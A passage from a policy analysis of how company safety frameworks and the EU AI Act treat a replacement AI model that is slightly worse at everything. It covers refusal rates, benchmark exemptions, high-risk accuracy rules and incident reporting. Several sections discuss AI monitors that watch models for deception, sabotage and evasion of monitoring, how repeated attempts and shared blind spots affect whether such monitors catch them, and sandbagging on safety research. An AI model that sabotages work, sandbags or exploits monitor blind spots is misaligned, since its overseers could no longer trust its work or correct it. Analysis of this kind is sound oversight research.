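Anthropic also made a narrower promise when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. According to an earlier copy of its policy page (2026), it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5 in capability, because it was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating research. It published such a report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April it published a separate analysis for Claude Mythos Preview, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), after judging that model significantly more capable than any before it. The wording of the condition has changed several times, but no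 version has required a report because of a decline in capability.

### What a Risk Report would do with Model B

Anthropic's duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months does apply to Model B. The report must cover all the models the company offers to the public, including weak ones, and give test results on their abilities and behaviour. It must also describe the safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

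Model B gives users less and makes two million extra errors, but this would hardly affect the outcome under the last requirement. The risks to be weighed are catastrophic, and nearly all of these errors would be ordinary. They would reduce the benefits slightly, but Anthropic does not assess benefits model by model. In February it concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because staying in business as a leading AI company let it do potentially beneficial things. A two-point drop in one model's scores would not weaken that argument.

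Anthropic may also analyse similar models together, so Model B would probably share a paragraph with Model A. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long, but its chapter on misalignment concentrates on Mythos 5 and Model 2 and covers all the other models in about one page. That is sensible in a report about catastrophe, since the strongest models are the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

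Outsiders can check only part of this. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August chapter on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the internal version of the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

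A user looking for a small decline would do better to read a system card, the document Anthropic publishes with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports small declines from earlier models in honesty under pressure and in factual accuracy, although the decline in accuracy was within the margin of error. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not require the company to act on such results unless they affect a catastrophic risk.

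### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a "high" and a "critical" threshold for each. OpenAI assesses every new frontier model it plans to release, which would include Model B if the company counted it as one. If Model B were an update or a smaller copy of an existing model, it would need a new assessment only if its abilities had unexpectedly and significantly increased, or if a change in how OpenAI offered it had made the earlier findings out of date.

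The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" for similar dangers and for harmful manipulation. The company reassesses a later version of a model if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. Neither framework has a threshold for ordinary reliability or for a model performing worse than an earlier version, though later revisions may have changed the details.

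The companies' recent decisions to hold models back follow the same logic. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical abilities in cybersecurity. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company that has paused such releases can still, in principle, replace an existing model with a cheaper, slightly weaker one.

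### Why a weaker model may be safer

These companies have a good defence, because they wrote the frameworks to prevent catastrophes, and a model that knows less and makes more mistakes is less useful to someone planning one. If the safeguards around Model A were strong enough, they should also be enough for Model B. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also sets lighter duties for weaker models.

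For misuse, the defence is even stronger than a two-point gap suggests. Suppose an attacker with no expertise needs the model to get ten steps right in a row and cannot tell when one is wrong. Model A, at 80% a step, would get through all ten 10.7% of the time (0.80¹⁰), and Model B, at 78%, would do so 8.3% of the time. A 2.5% relative decline in the success rate at each step cuts the attacker's chance of success by more than a fifth. An attacker who can check each step and try again would lose much less, but would also need less help.

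The defence assumes, though, that the weakened model still refuses dangerous requests as reliably as before. If Model A fails to refuse 1% of dangerous requests and the less capable Model B fails to refuse 2%, then out of 1,000 requests Model A answers 10, 8 of them correctly, and Model B answers 20, about 16 of them correctly. Model B therefore gives attackers nearly twice as much correct help.

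Anthropic's policy covers some declines of this kind. The company promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, and its classifiers must be at least as robust as the first ones it used, so making either worse than the earlier version would break a commitment. Once a Risk Report has described a safeguard, Anthropic must also either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy departures from it, and should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Because classifiers are separate from the model, they may stop many of the requests that Model B fails to refuse. A small decline in refusals might still go unreported if nobody considered it noteworthy.

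The defence also depends on the original assessment. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 or any of its less capable models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. If Anthropic has underestimated the risk from its strongest model, its weaker models may still be safer than that one, but nobody has shown that they are safe.

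### When people rely on the model

It is less clear that a weaker model is safer when its job is to prevent harm. Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor its internal use of other Claude models. According to thezvi's account of the August report, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 check records of this use for deception, sabotage and attempts to avoid monitoring. Further automated filters then select cases for staff, who read about 50 records a week. Opus 4.8 also reviews changes to the company's code, and thezvi infers that people no longer do most of these reviews.

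If Model A noticed 80% of dangerous actions as the monitor, and its replacement, Model B, noticed 78%, Model B would miss 22 in every 100 instead of 20. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's argument that it would catch a misaligned model depends partly on the model making repeated attempts. A model trying to do harm would probably need several attempts, and the company needs to notice only one.

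If each attempt has an independent chance of escaping notice, Model A would miss all five attempts about once in 3,100 cases (0.20⁵) and Model B about once in 1,900, a 60% increase in a very small risk. If the attempts all exploit the same blind spot, repetition hardly improves the odds of catching one, and the chance of missing all five is closer to 20% for Model A and 22% for Model B. The increase is only about 10%, but the risk is hundreds of times larger. In that case, finding the blind spot would reduce the risk far more than recovering two points of accuracy.

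So a small decline in a monitoring model would rarely be decisive. It could matter more if the same model also reviewed code, analysed safety experiments and helped write the risk assessment, because its mistakes in one job might hide those in another.

In February, Anthropic recognised that the risk of catastrophic sabotage depends heavily on how much people rely on models. It considered such sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight. Weakness is reassuring in the first case because people also rely on the models less. When Model B quietly replaces Model A, only the ability changes. The people using it are unlikely to notice, so they have no reason to check its work more often.

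### Honest mistakes and sabotage

The obvious threshold for this problem in Anthropic's policy is the one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It applies to systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that people rely on heavily, if they could plausibly carry out sabotage when "directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". Here "inadvertently" describes how a system comes to be aimed at sabotage, for example through training that unintentionally goes wrong. A model that misreads the results of a safety experiment because it is weak at statistics has no such aim.

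The February Risk Report was broader. As an example of sabotage, it described a model that altered the results of safety research "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". It also listed "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among the possible causes of harm. Model B could have fit that description if Anthropic had used it for important enough work.

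By August the description had changed. The definition quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* still mentions altering the results of safety research, but without the word "inadvertently". According to thezvi, the new version explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. A narrower definition is more practical because a company can look for signs of deception or hidden aims, but cannot reasonably treat every error as a threat to civilisation. Ordinary mistakes are also more likely to show up in ordinary checks, because the model is not concealing them.

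thezvi objects that the exclusion leaves out a real danger, and cites recent failures at OpenAI that led to the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face. In this account most of the harm was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training process, and no model had to be set on causing a catastrophe. The commentary also passes on a point from the AI researcher Nate Soares, that a model could carelessly launch other agents or train a new model that turned out to be misaligned. The first failure would be one of competence, and the misalignment would come later. These examples involve serious lapses by capable systems, so they are weak evidence about a model that is two points worse at everything. They do show that the line between mistakes and misalignment is hard to maintain when AI helps to build AI.

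The line is harder still to apply to a general decline in quality. The first of the eight routes to catastrophe in the August report is widespread sandbagging on safety research, in which a model holds back effort across many tasks. A model that did this skilfully would produce slightly worse work everywhere, and so would an honest model that was slightly less able. Anthropic's threat model covers only the sandbagging model, so someone has to establish why the work is worse before they can tell whether the threat model applies. Anthropic acknowledges that sandbagging is inherently difficult to detect.

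## The European code of practice and its lighter duties for weaker models

Company frameworks are voluntary, but the EU AI Act legally requires some of the same work. The Act covers every *general-purpose AI model*, roughly a large model that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Providers of these models must generally document them and comply with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models *with systemic risk*, must also assess and reduce the dangers to society as a whole.

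### Which models carry systemic risk

Article 3 of the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or the harm it could do to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that use the model.

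Under Article 51, a model can enter this class in two ways, as Vanschoren (2025) explains in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. It may have high-impact capabilities, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria that include benchmarks and the model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. *How to Comply with the AI Act* (2025), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above that threshold. The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model is 10²³ operations, a hundredth as many.

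The presumption does not depend on how well the model turned out. Commission guidelines quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) treat a provider's work on a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life. So if Model B is a pruned or retuned copy of Model A, it is legally still the same model and stays in the systemic-risk class. If it is a new, smaller model, it may fall below the threshold, in which case the systemic-risk rules would not apply to it.

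Under this definition, a model enters the class by catching up with the leading models, never by getting worse, and eventually leaves it if it stays the same while they improve. The experts who drafted the safety part of the code of practice wanted the rules to follow this logic. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. Their suggestions to the Commission included updating the threshold and giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

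### How a model earns lighter duties

The code of practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared it, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for models with systemic risk. A provider that signs the code must identify a model's systemic risks, test the model, decide whether the risks are acceptable and send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Every assessment must cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

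Appendix 2 of the chapter reduces this work for a *similarly safe or safer model*. The provider needs a *safe reference model* to compare it with. A reference model that went on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 need not have gone through the code's assessment, but a later one must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and a Model Report. The provider must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards, which the code assumes if the provider developed the model itself. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's systemic risks unacceptable.

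The new model then has to meet three conditions, separately for each systemic risk:

1. *Scenarios.* The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
2. *Benchmarks.* The new model's scores on relevant, light-weight benchmarks are all lower than the reference model's or equal to them, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may ignore minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
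3. *Other grounds.* No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

A model that meets them is free of several duties.

| Duty | Ordinary rule | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Qualified independent evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment | Not required |
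| Access for outside evaluators after release | Free access to the most capable version, its reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
| Regular update of the Model Report | Every six months for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Published summary of the Model Report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | Not required |
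| Published summary of the provider's safety framework | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | Not required if all the provider's models qualify |

The provider must still run its own evaluations, apply safeguards, monitor the model after release, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a Model Report. In the report, the provider must justify its choice of reference model and its claim that the new model is no more dangerous.

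Losing outside evaluation is probably the biggest change. It means nobody independent has to check the provider's comparison before the model goes on sale. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that giving outside evaluators more access reduces missed dangers and overestimates, and gives governments and customers more reason to trust the results, although it can strain a company's staff.

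A separate exemption in the chapter entirely removes the duty to protect a model against theft and unauthorised access if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 79% on everything. Model A, at 80%, needs the full set of protections, and Model B, at 78%, needs none. This is reasonable, since a thief would get nothing better than what is already freely available. The exemption is especially easy to apply to a uniformly worse model, because a model that was better at some tasks and worse at others would be hard to call inferior.

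### Model B under the three conditions

Suppose that Model B's provider compares it with Model A, which has completed the full assessment, and that the two-point gap also appears on tests of dangerous abilities.

Model B should meet the condition on scenarios easily, since it does the same things as Model A and does them slightly less well.

Model B meets the condition on benchmarks by being worse, but by chance it would beat Model A on about 22% of tests with 500 questions each. If the provider used four such tests for one risk, and chance affected each test independently, Model B would fail to beat Model A on any of them only 37% of the time (0.78⁴). With ten tests the figure would be 8%. The provider would probably have to rely on the allowance for negligible errors and minor increases. Worse models qualify more easily. A model that scored 60% would practically never beat Model A, so it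 would not need the allowance.

Only the condition on other grounds could stop Model B from qualifying for the lighter duties. Its first part, about known differences, offers little basis for excluding the model, because nobody can identify a component that explains the gap. A lower score is itself a known difference in capability, but it would normally be a reason to expect less danger. The second part, about "other reasonable grounds", is more promising because it does not require anyone to find a cause.

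The chapter's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes one such ground, "lack of performance reliability". It also includes a tendency to make things up, a large number of users, the level of human oversight and the use of a model for tasks beyond its abilities. The examples of possible systemic risks include major accidents and harm to critical infrastructure. If electricity companies across Europe used Model A to help run their networks and the provider replaced it with Model B, a regulator could argue that 10% more errors, in a system with few human checks, materially increased the risk of a major accident.

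The provider could reply that the chapter does not define "material", and that 10% more of a very small risk may not qualify. It could also point out that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, whereas any model can make mistakes, including old and weak ones. The regulator could answer that people trust only advanced models with such work, so the resulting accidents are specific to those models. The chapter supports that reading to some extent, because it tells signatories to consider the probability and severity of harm in cases of doubt. But the regulator's argument depends on how people use Model B. For a general assistant with no critical role, a two-point drop would almost certainly not be enough.

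Even if the regulator won, the provider would first have to meet the ordinary duties instead of the lighter ones. It would have to do more only if it then found a systemic risk unacceptable, in which case the chapter requires it to add safeguards and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The provider could take most of these steps without knowing why the model was worse, so the code does have remedies for a model that nobody can repair, but only when the danger is systemic.

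Some other provisions refer to any change in a model, including a decline. A provider must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk is materially undermined, for example because the model's capabilities or behaviour have materially changed. A small loss of ability would usually strengthen that case. Models whose capabilities and behaviour have not changed are exempt from the six-monthly update. If Model B were an altered version of Model A, it would not qualify for this exemption, but it would still be exempt as a similarly safe or safer model.

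The code therefore compares Model B with the provider's earlier model, the baseline most likely to reveal its decline, but only to check that Model B doesn't score higher. To get lighter treatment, the provider would have to tell the AI Office how Model B differs from the company's other models and show that its scores are no higher. The AI Office might thus receive a written record of the decline, while customers would have no right to a summary.

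### When a lower score means worse behaviour

The condition on benchmarks is easy to apply to a test of dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, where a lower score means less danger. It is ambiguous for tests of behaviour, because the result can depend on how the provider scores the same behaviour. If Model A refuses 99% of dangerous requests and Model B refuses 98%, Model B has the lower score and meets the condition as written. If the provider instead reports how often the models comply, the scores are 1% and 2%, and Model B does not meet the condition.

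Even within one category of risk, real benchmarks differ in what a high score means. For harmful manipulation, Vanschoren lists MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to talk another into sending it money, and TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. A high score on MakeMePay means the model is more persuasive, while a high score on TruthfulQA means it is more honest, if the score counts truthful answers. A model that became slightly worse at everything, including honesty, could score lower on both.

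The drafters seem to have had capabilities in mind, because the allowance for minor increases mentions only those. But the chapter also requires providers to run the benchmarks under its general rules for evaluations, which cover behaviour as well. A provider that took "lower" literally for a refusal test would go against the chapter's instruction to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. The sensible reading is that a score must indicate no more danger than the reference model's, whether higher or lower scores are safer on that test.

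If the condition covers only ability, worse behaviour has to fall under the condition on other grounds, which mentions both behaviour and safeguards. The provider only has to consider known differences and reasonable grounds for concern, so this works when the provider has noticed the change, but less well when nobody has measured a change from 1% to 2%. No condition specifically requires the provider to show that a model refuses dangerous requests as reliably as its predecessor.

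A low score can also hide a model's real ability. Suppose Model B knows as much dangerous biology as Model A but refuses more of the test questions. It will score lower, but anyone who gets around the refusals will have an equally capable assistant. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, would have the same effect. The chapter requires evaluators to use methods that bring out a model's full ability, to reduce the risk of sandbagging, and to have the resources to find and fix refusals or software bugs that artificially lower scores. A provider that follows these rules will be more certain that a lower-scoring Model B really is weaker.

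### The reasons for the exemption and its safeguards

The exemption follows from proportionality, the principle that effort should match the size of the risk. Without the exemption, a company that sells a model in three sizes would have to find outside evaluators for all three, even if the smaller two could do nothing that the largest could not. Under the chapter, providers also need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

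The idea was already in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which used the term "safe originator models" and required that no measure be too burdensome for its purpose. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, which comments on that draft, welcomed the earlier version of the measure because it avoided duplicate work on models derived from others. A regulator that is short of staff also has good practical reason to concentrate on the strongest models, and the drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. As with the companies' own frameworks, the reasoning depends on weaker models being safer.

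The status applies to one risk at a time, so a model might qualify for it on cyberattacks but not on manipulation. When comparing the two models, the provider must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information. The margin makes the provider less likely to overlook a dangerous increase in ability, but it doesn't help reveal a decline.

Another safeguard applies when a reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence suggests that its risks are not acceptable. Within six months, the provider must either find another reference model or meet the full duties for the dependent model, including any parts of the assessment it skipped. If Model A lost its status on 1 March, Model B could keep its lighter duties until 1 September, but the provider would still have to deal with any unacceptable risk in the meantime. The rule protects the public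 if the original judgement about Model A was wrong, but it does not apply merely because Model B has become worse.

The exemption also sets no minimum benchmark score. The provider could replace Model B with a Model C at 76% and then a Model D at 74%, comparing each with Model A. Each replacement would meet the benchmark condition more easily than the one before.

The safeguards also let the provider decide which benchmarks are relevant and what counts as negligible. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion in how they evaluate biological risks, and that differences in methods, baselines and reporting make their results hard to compare. These differences are less of a problem when a company compares two of its own models and tests both in the same way, but they make it harder for the AI Office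 to judge whether the company chose the right tests.

### A proposal to add safety benchmarks

Vanschoren recommends that the Commission use a "dual-trigger" system to decide which models carry systemic risk, considering both a model's general capabilities and its harmful tendencies as measured by safety benchmarks. He argues that high capability does not always mean high risk, and that a model less capable than the leading ones can still be dangerous if it readily helps with attacks or is easy to misuse. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published his study in a collection by outside experts, and the study does not represent the Commission's position.

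He suggests testing in two stages to limit the cost. Every general-purpose model would first take inexpensive capability tests, along with quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model that fell below a minimum capability and showed no signs of either risk would generally need no further safety tests, unless its provider designed it for a sensitive field or someone used it in one. Models above the minimum, and models for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, would go on to detailed tests for the main systemic risks.

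This might seem to suit Model B, especially as Vanschoren describes safety benchmarks more precisely as "risk and reliability benchmarks". But if the minimum lay between 78% and 80%, Model A would go on to the detailed tests and Model B would usually be exempt. If both models scored above the minimum, both would take tests on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and Model B would look slightly safer because it would do slightly worse on the parts that measure ability.

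The proposal would be better at catching a model whose behaviour had deteriorated, but only if the change were large. Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, a benchmark of prompts meant to provoke dangerous or illegal answers. A model whose failure rate had doubled from 1% to 2% would still look excellent by comparison. A sharp rise in harmful answers could put a model in the systemic-risk class even if it was behind the leading models, whereas a computing threshold or a capability test would not.

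Model B would undergo the detailed tests if a hospital used it for diagnosis, whatever its general ability. But the proposed tests would cover systemic risks, not missed tumours. Detecting that Model B is worse would require tests of ordinary accuracy and a comparison with Model A, and the proposal includes neither.

Vanschoren acknowledges that many safety benchmarks are immature and cover only some harms, and that providers can manipulate them. He recommends common standards, human testers who look for weaknesses, and an expert group to keep the benchmarks up to date. These measures would make the second trigger more reliable, but it would still respond to harmful tendencies and not to a general loss of quality.

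### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

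In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern particular incidents or the dangers of advanced models, and the published accounts mention no question about a general decline in quality.

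The Commission does not appear to have revised Appendix 2 or published guidance on it by early December. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risks. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. A similarly safe or safer model does not need these evaluators.

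Critics of the current system mostly want the AI Office to check more of what providers tell it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers still partly define safety by their own criteria and do not have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible without dictating them. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups, some researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They urge the EU to develop the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results. Such checks could show whether a provider had wrongly described a dangerous model as similarly safe or safer. If they confirmed that Model B was weaker than Model A in every respect, they would support the provider's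 case for lighter duties for Model B.

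## The EU AI Act's accuracy and incident rules for high-risk systems

The code of practice covers models, but most of the EU AI Act covers *AI systems*, the products that companies build from models. The Act legally requires ordinary accuracy from systems it classes as high-risk, so these rules are more likely than any threshold for dangerous abilities to affect a uniformly worse model. In July 2026, the EU postponed most of these rules until December 2027 or August 2028.

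### Which systems are high-risk

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under certain other EU laws, or if it is itself such a product. Lifts, toys and medical devices can be products of this kind. A system is also high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. The law firm Cooley gives employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure as examples. Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task, are exempt.

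The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what it is for, not how well it works. A general assistant that runs on Model B is not high-risk, however many mistakes it makes. But suppose a company sells emergency services a system that ranks calls by urgency, which is an Annex III use. The system first runs on Model A, which ranks 80% of calls correctly. The company then replaces Model A with Model B, which ranks 78% correctly.

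Five articles of the Act bear on the general quality of such a system, and none of them depends on a diagnosis.

| Article | When it applies | Must someone find a cause? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, accuracy | From the design stage onwards | No | A shortfall puts the system in breach of the Act |
| 72, monitoring | Throughout the system's life | No | The provider collects data and checks that the system still complies |
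| 20, correction | The provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act | No, but it must investigate the causes if the system presents a risk | The provider makes the system comply, withdraws it, disables it or recalls it |
| 79, systems that present a risk | An authority has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk | No | If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders correction, withdrawal or recall |
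| 82, compliant systems that present a risk | The system complies but still presents a risk | No | The authority orders appropriate measures to end the risk |

### The provider's own figure

Article 15, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare this level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Recital 74* explains that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

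The declared figure is the more precise of these baselines, and the provider chooses it. If the company declares 75%, the system with Model B exceeds that figure. Even if the system got worse and ranked 25 calls in every 100 wrongly, a quarter more than with Model A, it would still perform as declared. If the company had declared 80% and left the instructions unchanged when it switched models, the system with Model B would fall short. A cautious declaration therefore legally protects a provider, although a low figure may also put off customers.

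Because the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, a provider could not make a hopeless system lawful by describing it honestly. But a two-point decline is unlikely to breach this requirement. Model B may be as good as most competing products, and "state of the art" in such a law does not usually mean the best product available. There is also no settled way to measure the appropriate level. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had by then published only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, after missing two deadlines.

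An authority could instead argue that a system does not perform "consistently" if it ranks 80% of calls correctly one year and 78% the next. The company could reply that Article 15 is about how engineers design a system, and that a system which always stays above its declared 75% is consistent enough. Neither reading is obviously wrong.

Article 72 should at least produce the evidence, because it requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, in proportion to the risks. If the company had declared 80%, it would need to check about 2,500 randomly chosen calls to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that the true figure was 78%. That is manageable, provided someone can later establish how urgent each call was. But the article does not require the company to compare Model B with Model A or to publish what it finds.

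Providers also will not all measure the same things. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for monitoring plans, partly to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

If the data show a breach, the provider has to act under Article 20 even if it doesn't know why the system is worse. It can go back to Model A or take the system off the market. It could probably also correct the instructions to say 78%, if that level is still appropriate. That correction wouldn't improve how the system ranks calls, but the emergency services would learn of the decline.

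### What an authority can order

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can intervene when a system "presents a risk". According to ai-act-law.eu, Article 79 takes its definition of this phrase from the EU's general law on product enforcement and extends it to risks to fundamental rights. Under the general law, a product presents a risk if it could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose.

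It would be hard to argue that 20 wrong rankings in 100 are acceptable and 22 are not. An authority could reply that what is acceptable depends partly on what is possible, and that the two extra errors benefit no one if Model A is still available at a similar price. The definition allows that argument but does not make an earlier version the baseline.

Article 82 is the most useful provision for a model that nobody can repair, because an authority can use it without proving a breach, diagnosing a fault or pointing to a past accident. According to the European Commission's *Article 82*, the authority requires the operator to reduce the risk within a set period, and the Commission then decides whether the measures are justified. The company might have to restore Model A, have a person check the rankings, or stop using the system for the most dangerous emergencies. These measures would work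 whether Model B had a hidden bug or was simply weaker.

The company does not have to tell the authority that accuracy has fallen from 80% to 78% if the system still complies and the company sees no unacceptable risk. The authority would have to learn of the decline from complaints, its own inquiries or incident reports.

The Omnibus gives the AI Office similar powers over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If Model B's developer sold the emergency-call system itself, the AI Office could demand access to the system and explanations of how it works, order the company to keep its data, and inspect its premises. It could therefore obtain both the number of errors and the number of calls. It can also make a company's commitments binding and impose daily penalties for breaking them. In principle, a company under investigation could commit to a minimum accuracy, and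 the AI Office could enforce that minimum without knowing why the system had fallen below it.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is serious if it results, even indirectly, in at least one of four harms:

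- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The general deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days after the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

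The Act does not define "incident" or "malfunctioning", so their interpretation depends largely on the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. The Commission had to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. It presented a draft on 26 September in its notice *AI Act* (2025) and invited comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. The draft has several blanks where examples should be, and the Commission may change its interpretation.

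Under the draft, a system malfunctions if it does not work as intended or if it falls short of the performance the provider stated in the technical documentation. This again favours a provider that claims modest performance. If the stated accuracy is 75%, the emergency-call system does not malfunction in the second sense when it runs on Model B, or even on a slightly worse model.

The draft also lists "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions. The word "drops" seems to make earlier performance the baseline, which would help to catch Model B. The draft does not explain how large a drop must be to count as significant. A drop of two percentage points sounds small, but the same change can mean a 10% rise in wrongly ranked emergency calls, which sounds more serious.

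The draft's description of an incident as an *unplanned* deviation in performance creates another difficulty. If the company knew that Model B was less accurate and chose it because it was faster, the deviation was arguably planned, much like Anthropic's decision to lower Claude Code's default reasoning effort. If the company never tested Model B properly, the same drop fits the description better. The reporting duty would then fall more heavily on the company that knew less, which would be odd. The Commission could easily fix this by leaving out "unplanned."

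Even a large, unplanned drop in accuracy is not reportable unless it leads to one of the listed harms, and the draft interprets some of these harms narrowly. An infringement of fundamental rights counts only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale. The examples include a recruitment system that excludes people because of their ethnicity or gender, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people from particular ethnic groups. If Model B makes 10% more mistakes about every group, it creates no such pattern. A disruption of critical infrastructure must be irreversible, so a power cut that ends the next morning would not usually qualify on that ground.

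For medical devices, and for systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73 requires providers to report only infringements of fundamental rights. An error in a medical device that injures a patient therefore comes under the rules for medical devices, which also require manufacturers to report certain trends. The draft applies the exception for equivalent duties to much of critical infrastructure and finance.

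### Two extra errors in every hundred calls

None of these exceptions covers the emergency-call system if it is not a medical device and the company selling it is private and has no equivalent reporting duties. Suppose the system, running on Model B, ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint, and the caller dies waiting for an ambulance. Whether the death counts as the result of a malfunction depends on what the malfunction was.

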